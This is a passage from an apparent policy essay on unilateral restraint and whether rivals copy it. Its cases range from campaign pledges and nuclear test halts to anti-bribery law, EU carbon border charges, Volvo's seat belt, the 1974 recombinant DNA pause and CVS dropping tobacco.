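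The agreement lapsed with the election. When the state's other Senate seat fell vacant in 2013, two Democratic congressmen, Ed Markey and Stephen Lynch, signed a People's Pledge for their party's primary. Markey won and proposed another for the general election, but his Republican opponent, Gabriel Gomez, refused, as GBH (2013) reported. Gomez's campaign announced that it had raised $100,000 in the first days after he won the nomination, according to WBUR (2013), a small sum for a statewide race. He had reason to refuse, because a pledge favours the candidate whose own campaign has more money. Two candidates will usually sign only if each thinks the other would lose at least as much outside support. Outside groups returned to Massachusetts that year and ran many negative ads.

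Brown himself refused a pledge when he ran for the Senate in New Hampshire in 2014. Public Citizen's *Secret, Outside Money Will Dominate NH Senate Contest* quotes the president of Common Cause as "perplexed" that Brown would not even discuss one. Brown probably refused because he was now the challenger and expected outside money to help him.

Common Cause and Public Citizen, another advocacy group, wrote to candidates in more than 100 of the most contested races in 2014, and many more candidates than before proposed a pledge. Few pairs of opponents signed one, and most of those who did were in party primaries. WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014) observed that, as often as not, candidates seemed to demand a pledge so they could attack an opponent for refusing. A candidate who expects a refusal gives up nothing by proposing a pledge, so the increase in proposals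 is weak evidence of how many candidates wanted restraint.

### The Soviet halt to nuclear tests

Governments have occasionally given up a weapon or a weapons test before their rivals agreed to do the same. They did so even though no court can reliably make a rival government comply. Governments can also sometimes hide weapons from each other, whereas Brown could not have hidden a television advertisement from Warren.

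The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised that the halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. He extended it several times even though the United States kept testing, with more than twenty tests by the end of 1986. In December 1986 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February and the Soviet Union on 26 February.

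President Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to develop new weapons and to check that existing ones still worked. It also argued that nobody could verify a ban well enough, and that the Soviet Union could easily pause because it had just finished a busy series of tests. American officials could also point to 1961, when the Soviet Union ended an informal halt of almost three years with a large series of tests that it had evidently prepared in advance.

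The argument that the Soviet Union was giving up very little by halting tests weakened after the first few months, because American designers kept learning from tests while Soviet designers could not. Eighteen months without a test was a real sacrifice for a country that valued its arsenal so highly, even if it did not change the military balance.

Breaches were fairly easy to detect because seismic instruments abroad could pick up all but the smallest underground explosions. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences also let seismologists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This weakened the American objection about verification, but the United States still wanted to test for its own purposes. The Reagan administration behaved as though it were in a prisoner's dilemma, where proof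 of a rival's restraint is no reason to stop.

Gorbachev was in power throughout the first halt, so it never had to survive a change of leader, but a later one did. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, and Gorbachev declared a new halt in October 1991. The country broke up that December, and Russia kept the halt under Boris Yeltsin. This time the United States followed. Congress passed a law suspending American tests in 1992, and Bill Clinton extended the suspension after he became president. The Cold War had ended, and the United States needed new warheads much less than it had in 1985. The Soviet example was similar both times, so the change in American interests probably explains more of the difference in the American response.

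In 1996 countries began to sign a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it has never come into force because several states whose approval it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a secret test in 2020, which China denied. At that point neither Russia nor the United States had openly returned to explosive testing, but each had made clear that it might if the other did, so a halt that one country had begun unconditionally was now close to a conditional commitment.

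### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. He ended the American programme to develop them, ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limited further research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, poisons that living things produce.

The United States gave up a large and technically advanced biological weapons programme, but the government did not value it very highly. Germs act slowly, and the wind can carry them to the wrong people. The United States could also deter an attack with its nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are much cheaper than nuclear ones, so if they came to seem useful, poorer countries could acquire them and reduce the American advantage. Renouncing them was therefore attractive whatever the Soviet Union did, just as restraint in the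 five-firm example was attractive to a firm with a large enough private return.

Other countries soon appeared to follow. The Soviet Union had insisted that any treaty cover chemical and biological weapons together, but it dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it set up no inspectorate to check that they comply.

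The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme in secret. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that looked like a civilian drug business. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it without access to the site. Much better evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

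The lack of inspection also made the American example less convincing. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had stopped. The United States had destroyed its stocks and turned part of its main research centre, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, over to cancer research, but Soviet officials could imagine the work continuing in another laboratory. Unlike the followers in Hermalin's account of leadership, they could not see enough of the sacrifice to learn from it, and some took it for a trick.

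Every US government since 1969 has nevertheless kept to Nixon's decision, even after learning that the Soviet Union had cheated on a vast scale, because the United States still had little use for biological weapons. That makes it the most durable of the three arms cases. But the danger shrank much less than the number of signatures suggested, because the Soviet Union expanded its programme into the largest in history during the 1970s and 1980s, while other countries were joining the treaty.

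Governments still have no reliable way to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 President George W. Bush's administration rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that he would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. At the start of 2026 the convention was still in force, with nearly 190 members but no inspectorate. The United States was still accusing Russia of running an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denied.

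### Anti-satellite missiles

On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Such debris can stay in orbit for years and hit anyone's spacecraft.

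The United States gave up little. It had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and the pledge let it keep its missiles, improve them and test them without destroying anything. It also relied heavily on satellites, so it stood to lose more than most countries from additional debris. Like Nixon's decision, the pledge was probably worth making even if no other country copied it.

Many countries copied the United States' pledge not to conduct tests that destroy satellites with missiles. Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea and others made the same pledge within a year, and by late 2023, 37 countries had made it, including every member of the European Union. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution supporting the idea by 155 votes to 9. But only four countries had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, and of these, the United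 States made the pledge while Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained. Nearly all the countries that joined gave up nothing, because they had no such tests planned.

Russia and China objected that the pledge banned only tests, leaving the United States free to build and deploy weapons, and that the Americans had proposed it after finishing their own tests. They preferred their own treaty banning weapons in space. The United States considered that treaty impossible to verify and too narrow, since it would not stop anyone from building ground-based missiles. Each side wanted to ban the activities it thought would benefit its rival more.

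A breach would be easy to notice, because radar on the ground can follow the debris and several governments and companies publish what they track. No country is known to have carried out a destructive missile test against a satellite between the pledge and the end of 2025. That is encouraging, but there were only four such tests between 2007 and 2021, so a gap of more than three and a half years would not be unusual even if the pledge had changed nobody's plans.

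The pledge has outlasted the administration that made it. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and by the start of 2026 his government had not publicly withdrawn it, although he had ordered work on a missile defence system with interceptors in orbit. He could withdraw the pledge without the consent of Congress or any other country. Competition has continued in areas the pledge does not cover. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. Such a weapon could threaten far more satellites than a single missile, and because it would enter orbit before exploding, it would not count as the kind of test that the 37 countries had renounced.

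## What happened when one government imposed rules that others lacked?

The United States gave up little when it renounced biological weapons. In 1977 Congress hoped that banning foreign bribery would also cost little, but this time American companies would bear the loss if it was wrong. According to GAO's *Impact of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on U.S. Business* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, more than 450 companies had admitted making questionable or illegal payments, worth over $300 million in all. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which President Jimmy Carter signed in December 1977, made it a crime to pay foreign officials to win business. It also required companies with securities registered in the United States to keep accurate books, to prevent them from hiding bribes in secret funds.

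Companies from other rich countries could still pay bribes abroad. Germany and Britain did not prohibit foreign bribery and even let companies deduct bribes from their taxable income (Brewster, *Enforcing the FCPA*, 2017).

### The cost to American companies

GAO sent questionnaires to 250 companies chosen at random from the thousand largest American industrial firms. More than 30 per cent of the respondents with foreign business said the bribery ban was one reason American companies lost business abroad. These respondents had an interest in a weaker law, and GAO acknowledged in testimony that nobody yet had figures for the actual effect.

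In *Forbidden Payment*, Hines (1995) used four measures of American business activity in countries where bribery was common, and found that activity fell sharply after the United States banned its firms from bribing foreign officials in 1977. He concluded that the ban had weakened American firms without making bribery much less important in foreign business. If he was right, leakage was high, because competitors took the contracts and probably paid the bribes.

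Other economists found smaller effects or none. John Graham, writing in 1984, found no harm to American exports. In 2000 Shang-Jin Wei reported that American investors avoided corrupt countries, but not clearly more than investors from other rich countries did. Wei's data came from the early 1990s, when the American government was hardly enforcing the law, so his result is weak evidence of how much strict enforcement would have hurt American business.

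Between 1977 and 1996, the Department of Justice and the SEC, which regulates the securities markets, brought only 40 cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. The ten largest fines averaged less than $10 million. Brewster argues that successive governments deliberately limited prosecutions so that business would tolerate the law. The political scientist Ellen Gutterman argues instead that the Act survived because no politician could defend a vote to permit bribery. Both may be right, since moral embarrassment can keep politicians from repealing a law without leading officials to enforce it. The norm held in that Congress kept the ban, but for two decades companies had little reason to fear it.

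### Twenty years to a treaty

Several senators argued in the 1970s that passing the Act would show leadership and strengthen the American position in negotiations. Some legislators thought other countries might voluntarily adopt similar laws. The other major exporters did not, so these legislators had made the mistake that Brandt's model predicts for an optimistic first mover.

The Act gave American companies a reason to want a treaty. Some lobbied for repeal, but General Electric and others decided they could do well without bribes and pressed for rules that would bind their rivals too. Congress repeatedly told the president to negotiate.

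The negotiators failed in one forum after another. At the United Nations, talks broke down over Cold War politics and whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. In the trade talks of the 1970s, other governments refused to treat corruption as a trade issue. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had issued a general declaration against bribery in 1976, but its members did not change their policies.

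Opinion on bribery shifted in the 1990s. Economists gathered evidence that corruption held back poor countries, and the World Bank, which had treated it as a political matter outside its mandate, began to fight it. Bribery scandals at home made it awkward for European governments to defend bribery abroad. Britain, France and Germany still resisted an anti-bribery treaty because they feared losing large arms and construction contracts. The OECD did not even recommend ending the tax deduction for bribes until 1996.

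OECD members finally agreed on an anti-bribery convention in November 1997, after what the Los Angeles Times' *29 Countries Commit to Pact Against Bribery* called a "bruising diplomatic campaign" by three American administrations. The governments stated in the text that an essential purpose was to achieve equivalent measures in every member country.

Brewster doubts that the convention would exist without the Act, but she does not think the United States was mainly responsible for changing how officials saw corruption. The American example alone had not persuaded any major exporter to adopt similar rules. Persuading them also took twenty years of bargaining, new research and scandals in other countries.

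### Enforcement against foreign companies

Signing the convention did not make governments prosecute their own exporters. Brewster found in 2014 that well over half of the member states had never prosecuted a person or company for foreign bribery. The United States prosecuted some of those exporters itself. From 1997 to 2016 it brought 428 foreign bribery cases, and the ten largest penalties averaged $484 million. Seven of those ten penalties were against foreign companies, including $800 million for Siemens of Germany and $772 million for Alstom of France.

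American prosecutors could already prosecute some foreign companies for bribery. The original Act covered those with securities registered in the United States, and in 1998 Congress extended it to others that did part of their bribing on American territory. According to Brewster, the convention led foreign governments to accept these cases, so they stopped trying to obstruct them and began to help collect evidence. Prosecutors could then pursue American companies without causing them to lose contracts to foreign rivals, because those rivals also risked prosecution.

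The timing fits this explanation only loosely. *The Political Economy of the FCPA* (2017) counts just 52 enforcement actions by the end of 2000, three years after the deal. The rapid growth came later, and Brewster herself partly credits it to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a law against corporate fraud that gave prosecutors more tools.

The share of American companies that said they had lost out to corrupt competitors fell from 44 per cent in 2006 to 24 per cent in 2015, according to a business survey described in Corporate Compliance Insights' *U.S. Companies Are Losing Out on Deals to Corrupt Competitors*. But in *Foreign Bribery*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin examined 143 enforcement actions and found that most of the companies caught had not also committed accounting fraud. For those companies, the projects won through bribery were still profitable on average, even after regulators' penalties.

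### The 2025 pause

On 10 February 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening Foreign Corrupt Practices Act cases for 180 days, apart from individual exceptions, while it rewrote its guidelines. He argued in *Executive Order 14209* (White House, 2025) that excessive enforcement "actively harms American economic competitiveness". He told reporters that the order would mean "a lot more business for America" (The Washington Times, 2025).

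Companies had made the same complaint to GAO in 1981, when it was easier to justify. By 2025 more than 40 countries had joined the OECD convention, but many rarely enforced their laws, so an American company could still face rivals that were less likely to be prosecuted at home.

The pause ended after four months. Under new guidelines issued in June 2025, prosecutors were to focus on conduct that harmed identifiable American interests and on individual wrongdoers. Senior officials, rather than the specialist prosecutors, would now decide whether to open a case, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Issues Anticipated FCPA Enforcement Guidelines with Focus on US Interests* (2025).

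FCPA enforcement fell steeply in 2025. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* counts seven Justice Department actions that year, only two of them against companies. The average in Trump's first term was more than 40 a year. According to Jaeger, 2025 was also the first year since 1999 in which the SEC brought no FCPA cases.

The new priorities affected which cases went ahead in 2026. In May the Justice Department asked a judge to dismiss charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani and others over an alleged $250 million in bribes for solar energy contracts. One of its reasons, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026), was that the alleged conduct "did not have any effect on U.S. companies". In July the Scoular Company, a Nebraska agricultural business, agreed to pay more than $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials. The department stressed that some of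 the bribe money had reached people linked to drug cartels. The Scoular case was the only corporate action dated 2026 on the department's list when McBride wrote *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*.

The American norm has eroded but not collapsed, since individuals can still be prosecuted. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* reports two guilty pleas to FCPA conspiracy charges that month. In November, prosecutors brought the first charges under a newer law that targets foreign officials who demand bribes, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Brings First Charges Under The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026).

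Other governments have kept their own bans despite the American retreat. In April 2026 the European Union adopted a directive that sets minimum penalties for corruption, and in May a British defence company, Ultra Electronics, agreed to pay nearly £15 million over alleged bribery in Oman and Algeria. Once these governments had their own laws, they could enforce the rule without the United States, although Britain and the EU have never matched the scale of American enforcement at its peak.

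In July 2026 the American government also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports from Brazil, and one of its stated grounds was that Brazil did too little to punish bribery (Miller & Chevalier, *FCPA Summer Review 2026*). The United States could do this while relaxing its own enforcement because Brazilian exporters wanted American customers.

### How a large market exports its rules

A government with a large market may be able to spread its rules without tariffs. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described what he called the California effect, in which a rich jurisdiction sets a strict standard and foreign producers meet it to keep selling there. Because these producers have already paid for the change, they lose little if their own governments adopt the standard, and they may gain an advantage over domestic rivals that have not. German carmakers, for example,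 already fitted cleaner engines to the cars they exported to the United States, and Germany later pushed for stricter limits across Europe.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the idea in an article in 2012 and a book in 2020, both called *The Brussels Effect*. She argued that the EU can set rules for the world without persuading any other government, if five conditions hold. The EU's market must be large enough that companies would rather comply than leave. Its officials must have the expertise and legal power to enforce the rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the others too. Companies must be unable to avoid the rules by relocating. An investment fund can move to avoid a tax, but a food company that sells to European shoppers must follow EU food rules wherever it is based. Finally, making the strict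 version for everyone must cost less than making separate versions for Europe and the rest of the world.

Suppose a company sells 100 machines, 30 of them in a market with strict rules. The strict design costs $5 more per machine, and running a second production line costs $200. Using the strict design everywhere would add $350 for the 70 machines sold elsewhere, so the company saves money by making two versions. If other governments copy the rule and the strict market grows to 65 machines, using the strict design for the other 35 adds only $175. The company then makes only the strict version, even for buyers whose governments never adopted the rule.

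Apple has applied one EU rule worldwide and another only within the EU. After the EU required phones to use a common charging port, Apple put that port on its new iPhones worldwide in 2023. When another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores in 2024, it did so only in the EU. A second version of the hardware would have complicated manufacturing and sales, while software can check where a user lives.

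Bradford's last condition also helps explain why the FCPA spread so slowly. A company could bid honestly in one country and pay bribes in another. Foreign companies therefore had no commercial reason to extend American standards to the rest of their business, and American prosecutors had to punish them for what they did elsewhere.

### California's cars

California meets most of these conditions. Californians buy roughly a tenth of America's new cars, and the state has had its own air pollution agency since 1967. Because of its smog problem, California demanded cleaner engines than other states did. A carmaker that moves its factory elsewhere still has to meet California's standards to sell new cars there.

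The cost of making two versions did not stop many carmakers from building one model for California and another for the other 49 states for decades. The market alone therefore did not spread California's rules across the country, but legislation helped. Federal law generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but since 1967 California has been able to apply for a waiver. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards, provided that they copied them exactly, so that carmakers would never have to build a third version. In 1990 Congress also tightened the national standards, largely along Californian lines. California and the states that follow it now account for about 30 to 40 per cent of new car sales, depending on the rule.

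This arrangement depended on federal waivers. Trump's first administration withdrew one of California's waivers in 2019. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW still agreed with California to keep improving their cars faster than the weaker federal rules would require. Biden's administration restored the waiver in 2022.

The second attempt to block California's rules went further. California had ordered carmakers to make 35 per cent of their new cars for the 2026 model year zero-emission or plug-in hybrid, rising to 100 per cent in 2035. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions in which Congress cancelled the federal waiver that allowed this rule, along with two waivers for truck rules. The Senate's parliamentarian had advised that Congress could not cancel waivers this way, and California and ten other states sued the day Trump signed.

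In August 2025, four large truck makers then sued to stop California from enforcing a 2023 agreement. They had promised to follow the state's truck rules even if a court found that it lacked the authority to impose them, but now said they were caught between state and federal demands. When they made the promise, federal policy was moving in the same direction and competitors faced the same rules.

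After June 2025, California still had the same buyers, but it had lost the legal power to set conditions for selling to them, at least until the courts decided otherwise. No higher government can take that power from the EU, although its member states can weaken its rules.

### Europe's carbon charge

The EU has gone further than California by charging foreign producers for pollution outside its territory. Since 2005, European power stations and factories have had to hand in an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Foreign steel and cement makers did not face this cost, so the EU feared that production, and its emissions, would move abroad. To prevent this, it gave industries exposed to foreign competition most of their allowances free.

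The EU is now replacing the free emissions allowances with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Importers had to start reporting emissions in October 2023, and the charge has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Companies that import no more than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year are exempt, though the exemption does not apply to hydrogen or electricity. This exempts about 90 per cent of importers but keeps about 99 per cent of the emissions covered.

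To calculate the charge, the importer takes the emissions from making the goods, subtracts an amount matching the free allowances a European producer would get, multiplies the rest by the European carbon price, and deducts any carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose making a tonne of imported steel caused 2 tonnes of emissions, the benchmark for free allowances is 1.3 tonnes, and the carbon price is €80. In 2026 European producers get 97.5 per cent of the benchmark free, or about 1.27 tonnes, so the importer owes for 0.73 tonnes, or about €59. By 2034 the free allowances will have gone, and the importer will owe €160 on the same steel.

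If an importer cannot supply verified emissions figures, the EU uses default values with a mark-up. A cleaner-than-average producer therefore has a reason to measure and report its emissions.

### How much leakage was there?

Economists have found little sign of the leakage that the charge is meant to stop. In 2019 Naegele and Zaklan found no evidence of it in European manufacturers' trade. In 2022 Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, using data on more than 1,100 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014, found that companies subject to the European carbon price did not shift emissions from Europe to their operations elsewhere.

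These results are weak evidence of what would happen at €80 without free allowances, because they come from a period when allowances cost less than €30 and many factories got them free. Aichele and Felbermayr studied a broader set of policies in 2015 and did find a shift. Countries that had accepted emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, imported about 8 per cent more carbon in goods from countries that had not.

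Models of stricter policies predict moderate leakage. Branger and Quirion combined 25 such studies in 2014 and found an average of 14 per cent without a border charge and 6 per cent with one. A border charge can't stop all leakage. If Europe burns less coal and oil, their world price falls and other countries burn more. The charge also doesn't help a European steelmaker competing for customers in Asia, where its rivals pay no European carbon price.

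Foreign producers may also avoid much of the charge without cutting emissions. A steel company with one clean plant and nine dirty ones can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Like Apple, it has made two versions, and its total emissions have not changed. Economists will need several years of trade data to see how common this is, and importers will not begin buying certificates for 2026 imports until February 2027.

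### How trading partners responded

Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. India and China called it unfair to developing countries, which have emitted less in the past and have less money for cleaner factories. The United States sought special treatment, and the EU promised in a joint statement in August 2025 to work on more flexibility.

Several countries also expanded carbon pricing at home. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and Turkey passed a law that year to create its own. Britain decided that its own border charge would start in 2027. China and Turkey had been planning carbon markets for years, so the European charge was at most one of their reasons.

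A border charge can give other governments a good reason to start pricing carbon. In the 2034 example, if an exporting country charges its steelmakers nothing, the EU collects the whole €160. If it charges them €30 for each tonne of carbon, it collects €60 itself and the EU gets €100. The steel costs the same in Europe either way. Hoel's unilateral country, by contrast, gave its rivals a reason to cut their own emissions less.

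### Charging for access

The same method could change the choices in the original five-firm example, where each firm gained 3 points by being Fast. If a government charges every Fast firm 3.5 points for access to its market, a firm that wants to stay there does better to be Safe. A firm will adopt the rule if access is worth 10 points to it. If access is worth only 2, the firm will leave the market and stay Fast, since it would lose 3 points by being Safe. A small country therefore cannot match the EU's influence just by raising the charge.

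A company that adopts a safety rule cannot collect such a charge from its competitors, because it controls no border. It can demand safeguards from its suppliers or refuse to serve careless customers, and Apple can set conditions for the developers who sell through its app store. But competitors do not need a company's permission to sell to the same customers, so they can ignore its rule without losing business. To change that, the company must persuade its customers to demand the rule or a government to impose it.

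## What happened when one company or laboratory adopted a stricter rule?

A company can make its safety rule cheaper for rivals to copy, even though it cannot penalize them for ignoring it. Volvo did this with the three-point seat belt in 1959. Ford had tried to attract customers with safety in 1956, and people often cited that effort's supposed failure as a reason not to try again.

### Seat belts

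Ford built its advertising for the 1956 models around safety. Every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that was less likely to crush the driver's chest, and buyers could pay extra for lap belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet, which belonged to General Motors, sold more cars that year, and people in the industry made fun of Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, for selling safety.

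The comparison proves very little. Chevrolet had already outsold Ford in 1955, before the campaign, and in 1956 sales fell across the whole industry after a record year. Counts by model year show the gap between the two brands shrinking from roughly 250,000 cars to 160,000, although counts by calendar year are less favorable to Ford. Customers were also comparing engines, styling and prices. Estimates of how many buyers ordered seat belts range from one in fifty to one in seven.

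Ford toned down its safety campaign within months. Ralph Nader and other critics of the industry blamed pressure from General Motors, which did not want customers thinking about crashes while they chose a car. Whatever the reason, the campaign was too short to show whether safety could sell cars.

The engineer Nils Bohlin designed Volvo's belt, which held both the chest and the hips and could be fastened with one hand. Volvo made it standard in the front seats of cars it sold in the Nordic countries and let other carmakers use the patent for free. This lowered the cost of adoption for rivals, just as each adopter lowered the cost of restraint for the next in the five-firm example with falling costs, although rivals still had to pay for the belts themselves.

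In 1967 Volvo also gave its rivals evidence by publishing a study of 28,000 crashes in Sweden. People without belts had died at speeds as low as about 20 km/h, but nobody wearing the three-point belt had died in a crash below about 95 km/h. Volvo gave up licence fees, but in return it got a reputation for safety that it still advertises.

Volvo shared its seat belt design with other carmakers, but laws did much to put belts in cars and get people to wear them. Several American states required lap belts in front seats in the early 1960s, and federal rules required shoulder belts there too in new cars from 1968. Carmakers could not make customers wear them, though, and in the early 1980s only about one American in seven did. The Australian state of Victoria had made wearing a belt compulsory in 1970, and New York became the first American state to do so in 1984. By the 2010s, nearly nine in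 ten Americans in front seats wore belts.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He would then put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, who was teaching there, feared that escaped bacteria might carry tumour genes into people, and telephoned Berg to object. Berg asked other scientists about the danger, could not rule it out, and postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

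His decision bound nobody else, and such experiments soon became much easier. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that they could move genes into bacteria using plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Scientists who heard about this at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the second would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

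*What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research* (Fountain, 2026) presents the Asilomar conference as a lesson for AI leaders who want a slowdown. The conference ended the pause that the letter had begun. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in California in February 1975 and agreed on precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous would still have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's biomedical research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976 and required the institutions it funded to follow them.

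No breach of the 1974 request is known, even though the scientists were competing for discoveries and prizes. The request was fairly limited, covering only two kinds of experiment for about seven months. Scientists would also have found it hard to benefit from a breach, because they get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and publication would have revealed what they had done.

The letter's signers included some of the scientists best placed to win the race, and they controlled some of the materials needed for the experiments. Cohen, for example, sent his plasmid only to scientists who agreed to conditions on its use. Many scientists also feared that politicians would impose worse restrictions if they did not restrain themselves, and lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they might have to pay damages if anyone fell ill. Once the guidelines were in force, a laboratory that broke them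 could lose its funding.

The NIH guidelines became harder to follow when researchers had more to gain. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The scientists destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the public learned of the breach only months later. The guidelines did not bind private companies because they did not depend on NIH money, though most companies said they would comply.

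### Tobacco at CVS

CVS, one of the largest pharmacy chains in the United States, removed tobacco from more than 7,800 shops on 3 September 2014. Tobacco sales had been about $2 billion a year, according to Fortune (2015), or less than 2 per cent of the company's revenue. Its earnings still rose because it earned more from managing prescription drug plans, according to AJMC, a publication on managed health care. CVS had renamed itself CVS Health when it dropped tobacco, and the change may have helped it win business from employers and insurers, but the rise in earnings does not show that it did.

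After CVS stopped selling tobacco, smokers could easily go to another shop. Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, followed 8,952 households that recorded everything they bought. Only 185 had bought all their cigarettes at CVS in the three months before the change. Over the following year, 31 per cent of these households went at least six months without buying cigarettes, compared with 19 per cent of households that had never bought them at CVS. The CVS households were lighter smokers and had higher incomes. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that the CVS households were 38 per cent more likely to stop buying cigarettes, with a margin of error from 6 to 81 per cent.

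By that estimate, about 22 or 23 of every 100 CVS-only households would have stopped buying cigarettes anyway, and another 8 or 9 stopped because CVS no longer sold them. The other 69 kept buying them elsewhere. Leakage, counted in households, was therefore close to 0.9. It may have been higher among the 453 households that had bought cigarettes at both CVS and other shops, since they were no more likely to stop than people who had never bought them at CVS.

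Polinski and colleagues also compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15 per cent of the market with three states where it had no shops. They estimated that smokers in the 13 states bought 95 million fewer packs over eight months, or about five each, and describe this as a 1 per cent fall. These figures are hard to reconcile, because five packs would be 1 per cent of a smoker's purchases only if the average smoker bought well over a pack a day, which is more than most American smokers do. Purchases in the 13 states fell further behind month by month, with no immediate drop when CVS cleared its shelves. That pattern could also have arisen if smoking had been declining faster in those states for some other reason.

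CVS funded the study, and all the researchers worked for the company at the time. The household results are more convincing because they show a change among the people the decision affected most. They suggest that CVS reduced smoking, but by much less than the amount of tobacco it stopped selling.

The other big chains did not follow. In 2017 CVS was still the only one of the five largest chains that did not sell tobacco, according to *The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption*. The others could see what CVS had done and how its profits had fared, but they had less drug-plan business, or none, and some former CVS customers were now buying cigarettes from them. The rule spread mostly through law. San Francisco and Boston had banned tobacco sales in pharmacies several years before CVS acted, and Massachusetts and New York City later did the same.

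### The chemical industry after Bhopal

Hardly anyone can check how a chemical company runs its plants, though any shopper can check whether a pharmacy sells cigarettes. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. Trade associations usually leave their members' environmental practices alone, and according to Nash, they have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

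The chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, began in Canada in the mid-1980s. By 2000 the industry had adopted versions of it in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made the code a condition of membership in 1989. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

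King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether an industry's self-regulation program worked without penalties. Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. They used ten years of these reports, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Members of the self-regulation program owned larger plants than other firms, so comparing total emissions would have made them look worse than they were.

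The firms in Responsible Care in 1990 were dirtier than similar firms outside it. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to lose if the public turned against the industry. Over the next six years, members kept improving at about their old pace, while non-members sped up and improved faster than members. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half from 1987 to 1996, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the firms that stayed out.

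The evidence that Responsible Care made members worse is weaker than the evidence that it failed to improve them. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, the gap between members and other firms was no longer statistically significant. However, that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

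### Why careless firms join

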